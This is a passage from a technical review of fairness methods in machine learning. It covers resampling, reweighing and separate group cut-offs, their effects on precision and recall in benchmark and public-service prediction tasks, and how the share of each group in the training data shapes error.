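An earlier, smaller experiment helps to separate the effect of the training set's size from that of its make-up, although it also lacks a random sample as a control. In *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2019) under-sampled the Adult and German credit data to equalise the two labels, the two groups (by sex or by age), or all four group-outcome cells. They trained decision trees and random forests with five-fold cross-validation and 30 random seeds. Their cell counts imply the following training sets, before cross-validation sets aside a fifth of the data.

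| | Adult: records kept | German: records kept | Base rates within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 32,561 | 700 | Unchanged |
| Equal groups | 21,542 | 210 | Unchanged on average |
| Equal labels | 15,682 | 420 | Both moved towards 50% overall |
| Equal cells | 4,716 | 172 | 50% in each group |

On the German data, training without resampling gave the best accuracy and F1, followed by equalising the groups. Equalising the labels or the cells did worse. Equalising the groups kept only half as many records as equalising the labels but gave better classifiers, so the loss from equal labels must come mostly from the changed label proportions. On these data, the change acts like a higher cut-off, as it did with Fair-SMOTE.

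The census results also fit the idea that resampling moves the classifier's cut-off. Accuracy was highest with no resampling or with equal groups, lower with equal labels and lowest with equal cells. Equal labels gave the best F1 but also gave random forests their widest parity gap, much as SMOTE did in the tests of Chakraborty and colleagues. Valentim and colleagues suspect that equal cells did worse partly because few records remained. Only about one in seven census records were left, and training on a random sample of the same size, 4,716 people, would have shown how much of the loss came from having less data.

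### Who gains and who loses

An average over everyone can hide opposite changes in two groups. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured results separately for each group under eight methods, including reweighing and Fair-SMOTE. They used the same five data sets as the earlier comparison, with four classifiers and 20 random splits for each task. In 32 of their 44 tasks, a single protected attribute divides people into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.

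Chen, Li and colleagues tested whether the methods "level down", meaning that they close a gap by making predictions worse for everyone. Other researchers had observed this in image and text classifiers, but it did not happen in this study. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the advantaged group's rate of favourable predictions fell significantly in 52% and rose in 7%. The disadvantaged group's rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. They call this a zero-sum pattern, because one group's gains come with the other's losses. The table shows averages over the 32 tasks.

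| | Untreated | Reweighing | Fair-SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advantaged group** | | | |
| Favourable predictions | 48.9% | 44.6% | 46.2% |
| Recall | 70.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| False-positive rate | 33.4% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| **Disadvantaged group** | | | |
| Favourable predictions | 34.8% | 38.5% | 39.7% |
| Recall | 60.5% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| False-positive rate | 22.9% | 26.7% | 27.9% |

With reweighing, the advantaged group lost about as much recall as the other group gained. Most high earners in the census data are men, so shifts of this size would affect more men than women there and lower overall recall by about four points, even though the gap in recall had closed.

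Recall and the false-positive rate both rose in the disadvantaged group and both fell in the advantaged one, as they should if reweighing moves the two groups' cut-offs in opposite directions. Precision should have fallen in the disadvantaged group and risen in the advantaged one, because it depends on the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. On these averages, that ratio fell from 2.6 to 2.5 in the disadvantaged group and rose from 2.1 to 2.2 in the advantaged one. Chen, Li and colleagues count a higher false-positive rate as a benefit because it means more favourable outcomes. That is reasonable for a job offer, but less so for a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

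Reweighing did not significantly raise the advantaged group's rate of favourable predictions, or lower the other group's, in any of the 32 tasks. Fair-SMOTE raised the advantaged group's rate in 8 tasks and lowered it in 20. Its cell sizes alone do not explain this. Balancing the labels should make favourable predictions more common for both groups where favourable labels are rare, as they are in half the tasks. It should make favourable predictions rarer for both groups on the German credit data, but the disadvantaged group's rate did not fall significantly in any task. Something other than a moved cut-off, perhaps the synthetic records, must be affecting Fair-SMOTE's predictions.

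The remaining 12 tasks each use two protected attributes, which define four groups, such as white men and non-white women. The most advantaged group's rate of favourable predictions fell in 49% of combinations, and the least advantaged group's rose in 68%. The second most advantaged group's rate rose about as often as it fell.

Chen, Li and colleagues then tried to help one group without making the other worse off. They applied MirrorFair, a recent method that combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on a counterfactual copy, only to the disadvantaged group. Compared with applying it to everyone, this made accuracy significantly better in 2 tasks, worse in 2 and unchanged in 28, and it widened the parity gap in 16. The share of people with favourable predictions rose by 3.3 points over the untreated classifier, compared with 2.3 points when they applied the method to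 everyone.

An employer with a fixed number of jobs could not use this solution, since it avoids losses only by giving out more favourable outcomes. Kamiran and Calders had ruled it out for that reason when they required a constant number of favourable predictions. Chen, Li and colleagues also tried lowering the cut-off for the disadvantaged group alone, so that both groups would have the same rate of favourable predictions. Accuracy was significantly lower than with MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks, but the parity gap was also narrower in 19, so this does not show which approach loses less accuracy for the same reduction in the gap.

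### Reweighing on private synthetic data

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tests whether fairness methods still work when the training data are synthetic. Some organisations cannot share real records, so they release synthetic ones drawn from a statistical model of the real data. Adding carefully measured noise to that model provides differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much the release can reveal about any one person, but the noise also blurs the patterns that a classifier needs.

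They trained gradient-boosted trees, random forests and logistic regression on real and synthetic versions of four data sets, including Adult and COMPAS. They used 20 random seeds and always tested on real records. Their reweighing code came from AI Fairness 360, an open-source IBM toolkit that Chen and colleagues and Islam and colleagues had also used. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

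Reweighing was the most dependable of the three methods that change the training data. It narrowed the parity gap, especially on the synthetic data, and the recall gap to a lesser extent, with a moderate loss of accuracy and F1. Learning fair representations brought both gaps close to zero but reduced accuracy much more, and on COMPAS it sometimes left no records of one class, so training failed. The disparate impact remover changed little, which may help explain why it ranked well on accuracy in the earlier comparison, although there it narrowed gaps in more than half of the scenarios.

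On synthetic data, mitigation narrowed the recall gap by 11.9 points and the parity gap by 8.8 points on average across all the methods, including those that work during or after training. But it widened the accuracy gap between the groups by two points.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi also combined performance and fairness in one score, the distance from a classifier with perfect accuracy (or F1) and no gap. The best method that adjusts finished predictions beat the best one that changes the training data in 72.8% of 11,088 paired comparisons, by an average of 0.020. For a classifier with 85% accuracy and a gap of five points, that difference is worth about three points of accuracy. Islam and colleagues had found the opposite order on accuracy, with adjusted predictions 2% to 5% less accurate. The reversal may come partly from the score, which gives half its weight to the gap, and partly from the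 synthetic data. Errors in weights calculated from noisy records carry over to the classifier, whereas Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned the adjustments on real records that they had held back. The order did not change when they repeated the test with private synthetic records for the tuning.

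## Resampling in four public-service prediction problems

Most experiments on resampling for fairness use public benchmark data and set no limit on how many people the classifier can predict as positive. Public agencies often need a limit because they have staff or money for only a fixed number of people. Lamba and colleagues compared resampling with other methods on four problems with such a limit. Three came from their work with governments in Kansas, California and El Salvador. The fourth uses public data, so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. The data comes from DonorsChoose, a non-profit website where American teachers ask for donations for classroom projects.

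| | Jail bookings, Johnson County | Housing inspections, San Jose | School dropout, El Salvador | School crowdfunding, DonorsChoose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label | Booked into jail within 12 months | Violation within a year | Not back at school next year | Not fully funded within 4 months |
| Records | 61,192 people | 4,593 properties | 801,242 students | 210,310 projects |
| Features | 3,465 | 1,657 | 220 | 319 |
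| Base rate | 12% | 43% | 25% | 24% |
| *k* | 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Groups compared by | Race | Neighbourhood income | Age relative to grade | School poverty |

The positive label is a bad event in all four problems, but a positive prediction brings help, so the favourable outcome is a place on the list of *k*. Johnson County wanted to offer mental health care to people at risk of returning to jail, and San Jose wanted to find dangerous apartment buildings before someone was hurt. El Salvador's education ministry has programmes to keep students in school. In the crowdfunding problem, a hypothetical service would advise teachers whose requests are likely to fail.

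### Testing on the future

Lamba and colleagues trained models on past records and tested them on later ones, because a random split would let a model learn from 2018 records and then predict 2016 outcomes, which no agency can do. They fitted many models, including logistic regressions, decision trees and random forests, and chose among them by their results on a later period. They then retrained the chosen kind of model and tested it on a period later still. They repeated this with all the dates moved forward to get several tests. Only the training records were resampled.

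A companion study, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, used the same four problems. It had ten test periods for the jail and crowdfunding problems, nine for housing and five for dropout. In both studies the confidence intervals show how much results varied from one period to the next.

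Both studies judged models by precision at *k*. With *k* fixed, precision, recall and accuracy cannot pull in different directions. If *T* of the *k* selected people are positive, *P* people are positive overall and there are *N* people in total, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{T}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{T}{P},\qquad \text{accuracy}=1-\frac{k+P-2T}{N}$$

Accuracy, precision and recall all rise and fall with *T*. In many of the benchmark experiments, resampling raised recall and lowered precision because it changed how many people the classifier accepted. With a fixed *k*, that number stays the same, so resampling can only change who is on the list.

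Lamba and colleagues measured fairness by comparing recall between groups, because the worst error in an assistance programme is to miss someone who needs help. They expressed the gap as a ratio, so 1 means equality and 1.5 means that one group's recall is 50% higher than the other's. A ratio suits programmes that can reach only a few of those in need. The dropout model ranked about 300,000 students a year, of whom about 75,000 would drop out, so even a perfect list of 10,000 would include only 13% of the dropouts. Differences between such small percentages look trivial even when one group is twice as likely to get help.

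Without any fairness method, one group's recall was 30% to 100% higher than the other's in all four problems. In San Jose, for example, the models favoured buildings in higher-income areas.

### Six ways to resample

Lamba and colleagues tested six resampling strategies, each with both under-sampling and over-sampling. They over-sampled by duplicating records instead of using SMOTE, because synthetic records may violate constraints on the real features, for example by giving a person 2.5 jail bookings.

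The last column of the table below gives the factor by which resampling raises the disadvantaged group's odds relative to the other group's, for a flexible model that uses each person's group as an input. The factor comes from applying the odds argument to an invented case with base rates of 20% in the disadvantaged group and 30% in the other.

| Strategy | Ratio of group sizes | Base rate, disadvantaged group | Base rate, other group | Relative change in odds |
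|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1 |
| 2 | Unchanged | 50% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 3 | Unchanged | Raised or lowered to match the other group | Unchanged | 1.7 |
| 4 | Unchanged | 50% | Unchanged | 4 |
| 5 | 1:1 | 50% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1:1 | Raised or lowered to match the other group | Unchanged | 1.7 |

These combinations are based on three ideas. Equal group sizes (strategies 1, 5 and 6) should make errors in both groups count equally in training. Equal base rates (2, 3, 5 and 6) should stop the model from using group membership as a predictor. A base rate of 50% (2, 4 and 5) should prevent problems that arise when positives are rare.

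The last column suggests that the strategies differ less than they appear to. Only the relative change in odds can affect a list of fixed length, so strategies 2, 3, 5 and 6 should produce nearly the same list, and strategy 1 nearly the same list as no resampling.

### Two problems improved and two did not

Many of the strategies narrowed the recall gap in the crowdfunding and dropout problems, but none gave fair results for jail bookings or housing. In the crowdfunding problem, strategies 2, 3, 5 and 6 all helped, as one would expect if they amount to the same change in odds.

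Deleting the protected attribute had a similar pattern of effects. It narrowed the gap somewhat in the crowdfunding and dropout problems, with a moderate loss of precision in the dropout problem. It had no effect in San Jose and slightly widened the gap in Johnson County. Lamba and colleagues suggest that resampling and deletion may both work by weakening the model's reliance on group membership.

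If so, the failures may occur because equalising base rates changes the odds by an amount that depends only on the base rates, while the recall gap also depends on how well the model recognises positives in each group. Lamba and colleagues did not test this explanation. Where two groups have the same base rate, strategies 2, 3, 5 and 6 change nothing, however wide the recall gap is. Where the disadvantaged group has the higher base rate, these strategies push its members down the list.

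Strategy 4 had the most erratic effects, ranging from almost none to large gaps in either direction. It is the only strategy that sets one group's base rate to 50% and leaves the other's unchanged, so it can create a strong link between group and label that was not in the original data. The odds argument gives a rough idea of the link's size. If both groups had the overall base rate, strategy 4 would multiply the disadvantaged group's odds by 7.3 in the jail data, about 3 in the dropout and crowdfunding data, and only 1.3 in the housing data.

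The argument does not explain the result in the crowdfunding problem, where Lamba and colleagues report that strategy 4 left nobody from the protected group on the list. Raising a group's odds should put more of its members on the list, and with an overall base rate of 24%, the group's own rate is unlikely to have been above 50% before resampling. They may have swapped the two groups in their description, since a list with nobody from the other group would be just as lopsided.

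Over-sampling and under-sampling gave similar results for the same strategy. This partly compensates for the lack of a random sample of the same size, because the two versions have the same composition but different numbers of records. Losing records therefore seems to have done little harm, even though balancing the labels by under-sampling would discard about three quarters of the jail data. The housing data set is much smaller, but its base rate is 43%, so the same step would discard only about one record in seven.

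The effect on precision is less clear. Lamba and colleagues plot precision at *k* for each strategy with 95% confidence intervals, but they give no figures in the text. In principle, a well-calibrated model already gets the highest expected precision by selecting the *k* people with the highest probabilities, so changing one group's odds cannot raise it. With only five to ten test periods, the intervals are probably too wide to reveal a loss of about one percentage point. Lamba and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot know in advance which strategy, if any, will narrow the gap, or how it will affect accuracy.

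### A separate cut-off for each group

The main alternative to resampling leaves the training data unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. To set the cut-offs, Rodolfa and colleagues ranked people within each group and calculated the group's recall if the list stopped at each person. They then merged the groups in order of this recall, took the first *k* people and counted how many came from each group. In the next period, they selected the same number from each group. Fixing the number selected from each group, instead of the score cut-offs, keeps the list at *k* people when scores drift.

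Separate cut-offs narrowed the recall gap in all four problems and removed it in most cases, with a negligible loss of precision. In the companion study, precision never differed by more than one percentage point, and tests for a difference gave *p*-values between 0.47 and 0.84. With so few periods, these *p*-values do not prove that the loss is zero, but one point is small compared with the recall gaps. Across all the models fitted for one period of the jail data, separate cut-offs lowered precision by an average of 0.06 points.

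Lamba and colleagues also tried methods that work during training or choose among trained models. One method constrained the recall gap while training the classifier. It barely helped in three problems and widened the gap in the dropout problem, probably because it equalises recall at the classifier's usual cut-off rather than among the top *k*. Choosing the fairest of many models closed the gap in the crowdfunding problem but lost nearly half the precision. In the jail problem, it still left a recall ratio of 1.27.

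Lamba and colleagues found that choosing the best model for each group and combining them worked about as well as using a single model with separate cut-offs for each group. But the combination also used separate cut-offs, and it did not improve fairness with a single cut-off. Setting separate cut-offs for models trained on resampled data removed the gaps that resampling had left, but precision was no better than with separate cut-offs alone.

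Cruz and Hardt (2023) also found support for separate cut-offs, using larger data sets, in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained 11,000 models on US census and medical survey data. They argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair because the methods started from models of different quality or closed the gap in error rates between groups to different degrees. To correct for this, they first "unprocessed" every model by choosing the cut-offs that gave it the highest accuracy, whatever the gap. They then took the most accurate model and set cut-offs for each group to achieve any desired gap. This approach matched or beat every other method at every size of gap.

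Cruz and Hardt did not test resampling or fix the number of positive predictions, so their evidence bears on the four problems only indirectly. The two methods they tested for changing the data were learning fair representations and a technique that removes correlations with the protected attribute. They explain that if a model's probabilities are close to the true ones, adjusting the cut-offs is close to the best that any method can do, and this should apply to resampling too.

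### Why a fixed list keeps the cost low

Suppose that 480 white people and 480 non-white people will return to jail, and that a list of 500 people includes 150 of these white people and 100 of these non-white people. Precision is 50%, and recall is 31% for white people and 21% for non-white people, a ratio of 1.5. To close the gap, the county drops the 50 white people with the lowest scores on the list and adds the next 50 non-white people. If half of those dropped would have returned to jail and 45% of those added will, the list loses 25 true positives and gains 22 or 23. Recall is then about 26% in both groups, and precision has fallen by only half a percentage point.

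Precision falls only slightly because the people who change places have nearly the same probability of being positive. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this is typical of short lists. The cut-off is then high enough that positives are common on both sides of it, so a few swaps change recall a lot. With a longer list, the cut-off falls among people who are mostly negative, and closing the same gap takes more swaps. In the jail problem, Rodolfa and colleagues found almost identical precision with and without separate cut-offs at every list length they tried.

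Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, only partly agree. They used six other data sets, including Adult and COMPAS, and varied the share of people selected from 1% to 100%. Equalising recall lowered precision by an average of 0 to 1.4 points, depending on the data set, and equalising selection rates lowered it by 0.1 to 6.9 points. But on four of the six data sets, precision fell most when few people were selected. They found that the loss was small in such cases only if the base rate was much higher than the share selected and the model was good enough.

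The dropout problem meets the first condition, since about 3% of students get help and 25% drop out. In San Jose, the list covers about 11% of properties and the base rate is 43%. Johnson County is a closer case. In *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) reported about 8,000 eligible residents at any one time, so 500 places would cover about 6% of them, and the base rate is 12%. They also found that the model ranked Black, white and Hispanic people about equally well near the top of the list but ranked Black people worse further down. Separate cut-offs might therefore reduce precision more if the county also helped people at moderate risk. The field trial gave some reason not to extend help to them, because outreach worked best for those at highest risk.

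Equalizing recall can greatly reduce the number of true positives when a model has much less information about one group. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) proved in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that this loss has no upper limit. Suppose there are 100 places for two groups of 5,000 people, each with 500 positives. The model identifies every positive in group A but has no information about individuals in group B, where anyone it picks has a 10% chance of being positive. Selecting only from group A gives 100 true positives. Equal recall requires giving about 91 places to group B and 9 to group A, which finds only about 18 true positives. The loss grows as positives become rarer.

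Resampling would not help here, since the base rates are already equal. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a weaker rule, which compares each group's true positives with the number the group would have if it received all the places. That number is 100 for group A and 10 for group B. The rule gives each group 50 places, and the resulting list contains 55 true positives.

### When law or missing data rule out separate cut-offs

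Separate cut-offs treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, point out that Section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment, and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts lenders similarly. These laws cover jobs and credit, not dropout programmes or building inspections. The legal risk also depends on the protected attribute, so a cut-off based on school poverty raises different questions from one based on race.

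Singh and colleagues propose a single cut-off for everyone, chosen to balance missed cases, false alarms and the recall gap, and then raised if it would select more people than the programme can serve. In more than 80% of the settings they tested, the limit on places determined the cut-off. In those settings, the programme selects the *k* people with the highest scores, and giving more weight to fairness does not change who is selected. With a fixed *k*, a single cut-off can narrow the gap only if the scores change.

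Resampling is one way to change the scores without requiring the model to use the protected attribute when it makes a prediction. But a resampled model that does use the attribute can in effect apply a separate cut-off to each group, so the legal objection may still apply.

Both methods also need group data. Separate cut-offs require knowing the group of everyone the programme might select, while resampling requires it only for the training records. Lamba and colleagues warn that neither method applies directly when group membership is uncertain. They mention methods that estimate a person's group and outcome together, but did not test them because they knew the groups in all four problems.

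## Changing the share of each group while the sample size stays fixed

Most of the methods so far change the ratio of positives to negatives within a group. Resampling can instead change how many training records come from each group while keeping those ratios fixed, as Lamba and colleagues did when they made two groups equal in size.

A direct test draws many training sets of the same size from one pool of data, varies one group's share from 0% to 100%, and scores every classifier on the same held-out people. The training set whose group shares match the pool's is a random sample, so it serves as the control. Because all the training sets are the same size, differences in the classifiers' scores cannot come from a loss of records.

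By the odds argument, changing a group's share of the sample should not move its cut-off, but training on more examples from a group may help the model learn that group's pattern better. Precision and recall can then rise together, which moving the cut-off cannot achieve. The main experiments of this kind report accuracy or AUC, not precision, so the effect on precision has to be inferred.

### Men and women in chest X-rays

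Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the 48,568 images. Men and women had the same number of cases of each disease, so changing the share of women could not change the disease rate. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times and measured the AUC for men and women separately.

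Networks trained only on images of men did worse on women than networks trained only on images of women, and the reverse held for men. When one sex supplied 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than when it supplied 50%. Raising the share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference, even though for women this meant replacing about 24,300 images of men with images of women. The pattern was the same with two other network designs and with a second collection of X-rays, CheXpert.

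Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment but used only one image per patient, because some patients in the NIH data have as many as 184 X-rays and a few people can dominate the training. They compared training sets of the same size with 0%, 50% and 100% women. The share of women mattered strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain the gaps between the sexes. For collapsed lungs in the NIH data, the networks did better on men even when every training image showed a woman. In the CheXpert data, they did better on women.

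One suggested cause of the gap is that breast tissue casts a shadow over part of the lung, which *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes as a difficulty for human radiologists too. The gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped the lower two fifths off every image. They then trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps for collapsed lungs appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the network was trained on. Something in those images or their labels is probably responsible, and adding more women to the training data would not fix it.

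### Five data sets with a sliding mix

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, ran the same kind of experiment on five data sets and also measured the error over the whole population. This is the average of the two groups' errors, weighted by their shares of the population rather than of the training data.

| Data | Groups | First group's population share | Training records | Task |
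|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 photographs | Animals, vehicles | 10% | 10,000 | Moves by air or by land |
| ISIC skin images | Aged 55 or over, under 55 | 43% | 4,092 | Malignant or benign |
| Goodreads book reviews | History, fantasy | 38% | 50,000 | Rating from 1 to 5 |
| Online courses | Secondary education at most, more | 16% | 3,897 | Earns a certificate |
| Adult census data | Women, men | 50% | 10,771 | Income over $50,000 |

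Rolf and colleagues chose some of the population shares themselves. They set animals at 10% of the photograph population and women at half of the census population, although women make up only a third of the census records. They fixed the training size at the number of records available in the smaller group, so that this group could fill the whole training set. They tried 25 different group shares in the training set and drew ten random training sets at each.

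The photographs are the clearest test because half of each group moves by air, so changing the mix leaves the labels balanced. Error over the whole population rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. With the skin images, it rose when older patients made up less than 20%. Between these extremes, and over most of the range in the other data sets, the population error was nearly flat. The two groups' errors could still change considerably, one falling as the other rose. A designer can often choose a mix that lowers error for the worse-served group with little loss of overall accuracy.

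### A formula for a group's error

Rolf and colleagues describe the error of a group *g* with a formula in three parts:

$$\text{error}_g \;\approx\; \frac{s_g}{n_g^{\,p}} \;+\; \frac{t_g}{n^{\,q}} \;+\; f_g$$

Here *n*₉ is the number of training records from the group and *n* is the total number. The first part shrinks only as the group's own records increase, while the second shrinks as the total increases. The third, *f*, is a floor that more data does not lower.

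A linear regression that predicts pay from experience shows where the parts come from. Suppose each extra year adds the same amount for men and women, but their starting levels differ. Only women's records help to estimate the women's starting level, so this estimate contributes an error proportional to 1/*n*₉. Everybody's records help to estimate the value of a year, so the error from that estimate shrinks as *n* grows. The floor is the ordinary scatter of pay around the line.

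If the total *n* is fixed, the second and third parts do not depend on the mix. For two groups A and B, let γ be A's share of the population and α its share of the training data. The part of the population error that the mix can change is

$$\frac{1}{n^p}\left[\gamma\,\frac{s_A}{\alpha^{p}}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{s_B}{(1-\alpha)^{p}}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best mix:

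$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}=\left(\frac{\gamma\,s_A}{(1-\gamma)\,s_B}\right)^{1/(p+1)}$$

Suppose A is 10% of the population, the two groups have the same *s*, and the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of records, so *p* = 1. The right-hand side is then the square root of 1/9, or 1/3. The training data should therefore contain one record from group A for every three from group B, which makes group A 25% of the total.

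This happens because each added record lowers a group's error by less than the one before. When the data match the population, A has a ninth as many records as B, so one more record lowers A's error by 81 times as much as it would lower B's. Only a ninth as many people benefit, so the total gain is nine times as large. Replacing B's records with A's keeps lowering the overall error until the ratio of A to B is 1:3. At that ratio, an extra record helps A nine times as much but reaches a ninth as many people, so the gains are equal.

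| Share of training data from the 10% group | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's own part of the error | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Group B's own part of the error | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Weighted by population | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The units are arbitrary. Compared with a random sample of the same size, the best mix lowers the part of the population error that depends on sample size by a fifth, and lowers group A's part by 60%. Equal group sizes give no lower population error than the random sample, and when *p* = 1 and *s* is the same for both groups, this holds whatever the size of the smaller group. If the floor makes up most of the error, the overall gain will be much smaller than a fifth.

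Rolf and colleagues proved that, with more than two groups and equal *s*, any group whose population share is at or below the average should get at least that share of the sample. Groups above the average can also gain. In a population split 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%, the formula with *p* = 1 gives shares of about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%, so the second group gains even though it starts above the 25% average.

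### When 25% is the wrong answer

The best share for a group depends on how fast error falls as its sample grows. With *p* = 0.5, the 10% group should supply 19% of the data, and with *p* = 2 it should supply 32%. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to their five data sets with a separate exponent for each group. Their estimates of *p* ran from 0.02 to 0.54, which means error fell much more slowly than the textbook case assumes.

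For the photographs, the estimates give a best share of about 26% for animals. (This treats the published estimates as the multipliers *s*; treating them as square roots would imply an error rate below 1% for women in the census data.) The slow learning lowers the share towards 19%, but animals are harder to classify than vehicles, which raises it again. By the formula, increasing the share of animals from 10% to 26% cuts the error on animals from about 7.5% to 4.8%, raises the error on vehicles from 1.3% to 1.4% and lowers the population error from 1.9% to 1.8%.

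Changing the share of women in the training set has little effect on error rates in the census data. Increasing the number of women from 1,000 to 10,000 in a training set of 10,771 should lower the error rate for women by about 0.3 percentage points, from roughly 7%, and raise it for men by about 0.7 points, from roughly 17%. This fits Valentim and colleagues' finding that equalising the groups did little harm to accuracy on these data.

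A group being more difficult calls for more records only when the difficulty comes from a high *s*. If group A makes up 10% of the population, its best share of the training data is half when its *s* is nine times group B's, and 10% when its *s* is a ninth of B's. The floor *f* does not enter the formula, so collecting more records from a group whose outcomes are simply hard to predict would waste them.

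Nobody knows these parameters before collecting data, so Rolf and colleagues tried estimating them from a pilot sample of 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews. They fitted the formula to this sample and chose the mix that should minimise the error of the worse-served group in a new training set of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. The chosen mix gave a lower worst-group error than the population shares or equal shares did, without raising the overall error. But the method was unreliable for sets of 40,000, eight times the size of the pilot. The suggested share of history reviews ranged from almost zero to 82% over ten pilots, while the best share in hindsight was 7%.

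The 25% answer also fails if the groups follow the same pattern. The first part of the formula is then zero, and any mix is as good as any other. A related case is a single model with weights that make the training data count as though they matched the population. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) gives a bound on the extra error of such a model, for methods such as regularised logistic regression, which is proportional to

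$$\frac{\lambda^2}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_0}$$

where λ is the weight on the first group and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the group sizes. This is smallest when the first group's share of the data equals λ, so a 10% group should supply 10%. The population share enters as a square here because the groups' records feed one shared set of parameters, whereas in the formula of Rolf and colleagues each group also has something of its own to learn.

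*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) reports simulations of linear regression with two groups. When the groups followed similar rules, each group's best share of the sample was close to the weight given to its error. As the rules became more different, the best share moved towards one half, because the model needed enough records from each group to estimate how that group's features vary.

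More data can also make a classifier worse, which the formula rules out. The full collection of skin images includes 7,401 training images from a study called SONIC, all of them benign and many marked by coloured dots. Rolf and colleagues trained one network on all 16,965 images and another without SONIC. The AUC on patients from the other studies was 0.890 with SONIC and 0.905 without it.

### Weights are a poor substitute for records

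Someone who cannot collect more records from a small group can give the existing ones more weight, but this makes the bound above larger. Suppose a group is 10% of the population but only 100 of 10,000 training records. Weighting the group up to 10% makes the bound 82% larger than for 10,000 representative records, which is about what 5,500 representative records would give. Without the weights, the model would be trained as if the group were only 1% of the population.

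Rolf and colleagues proved a similar point about estimating the error that training tries to minimise. Unless the weights are inversely proportional to the spread of the errors within each group, some other mix of records estimates that error with less random variation. If the spread is equal across groups, it is best to collect the groups in the desired proportions and use no weights.

Their experiments mostly agree. Weighting had little effect on the random forests for the census and course data, and it increased the error of the logistic regression on book reviews. On the images, it helped when one group was almost absent from the training set. A method that minimises the highest error of any group did better than plain weighting. Both methods helped less when the training set already had a good mix of groups.

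### Why the mix matters for some groups and not for others

The formula describes how strongly a group depends on its own records but does not explain why. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for neural networks, which they call the latent separation hypothesis. A network turns each image or text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer makes the decision from that list. They propose that the mix of groups matters when the network represents cases with the same label differently depending on their group. If sick men and sick women have similar representations, a rule learned from the men will also work for the women.

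One example uses handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the task is to tell odd from even. The network's representations of red and green digits were nearly the same, while those of digits below five and the rest were about twice as far apart. Leaving one colour out of the training data barely changed accuracy on that colour, but leaving out the low or the high digits sharply reduced accuracy on them. Both groupings have equal group sizes, label proportions and starting accuracy, so none of these can explain the difference.

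They also proved a limited version of the hypothesis. It assumes that the representation is fixed, that two last layers come from training sets that differ only in group shares, and that the test population is the same for both. The distance between groups is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If this distance is at most ε within each label, then for either group *a*

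$$|\text{Acc}'_a-\text{Acc}''_a|\;\le\;2\varepsilon+|\text{Acc}'-\text{Acc}''|$$

where Acc′ and Acc″ are the balanced accuracies of the two models. The proof is short. Within a label, each group's representations are within ε of the overall ones, so a model's accuracy on the group is within ε of its accuracy on everyone. That holds for both models, which gives 2ε, and the last term is the difference between the models' overall accuracies. In the experiments, the overall accuracies were nearly the same whatever the mix.

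Under the theorem, a small separation guarantees a small effect, but only experiments can show whether a large separation produces a large effect. Alloula and colleagues estimated the distance one number at a time and took the average. This can miss differences that appear only when the numbers are combined, so their calculated bounds are not strict guarantees.

Besides the digits, they used chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), skin images (HAM10000) and online comments (Civil Comments). For each attribute they made 11 training sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. On each set they fine-tuned a network that had already learned the task from a random subset. The table shows how many percentage points a group's balanced accuracy changes as its share goes from 0% to 100%, when fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. Each figure is the slope of a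 straight line fitted to the results, averaged over the two groups.

| Data and task | Attribute | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: fluid around the lungs | Viewing angle | 3.4 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| | Age | 0.9 |
| | Sex | 0.4 |
| | Race | −0.3 |
| Skin images: malignant or benign | Source of the image | 12.9 |
| | Place on the body | 8.2 |
| | Sex | 5.8 |
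| | Age | 4.9 |
| Comments: toxic or not | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| | Mentions race | 3.7 |
| | Mentions gender | 2.3 |

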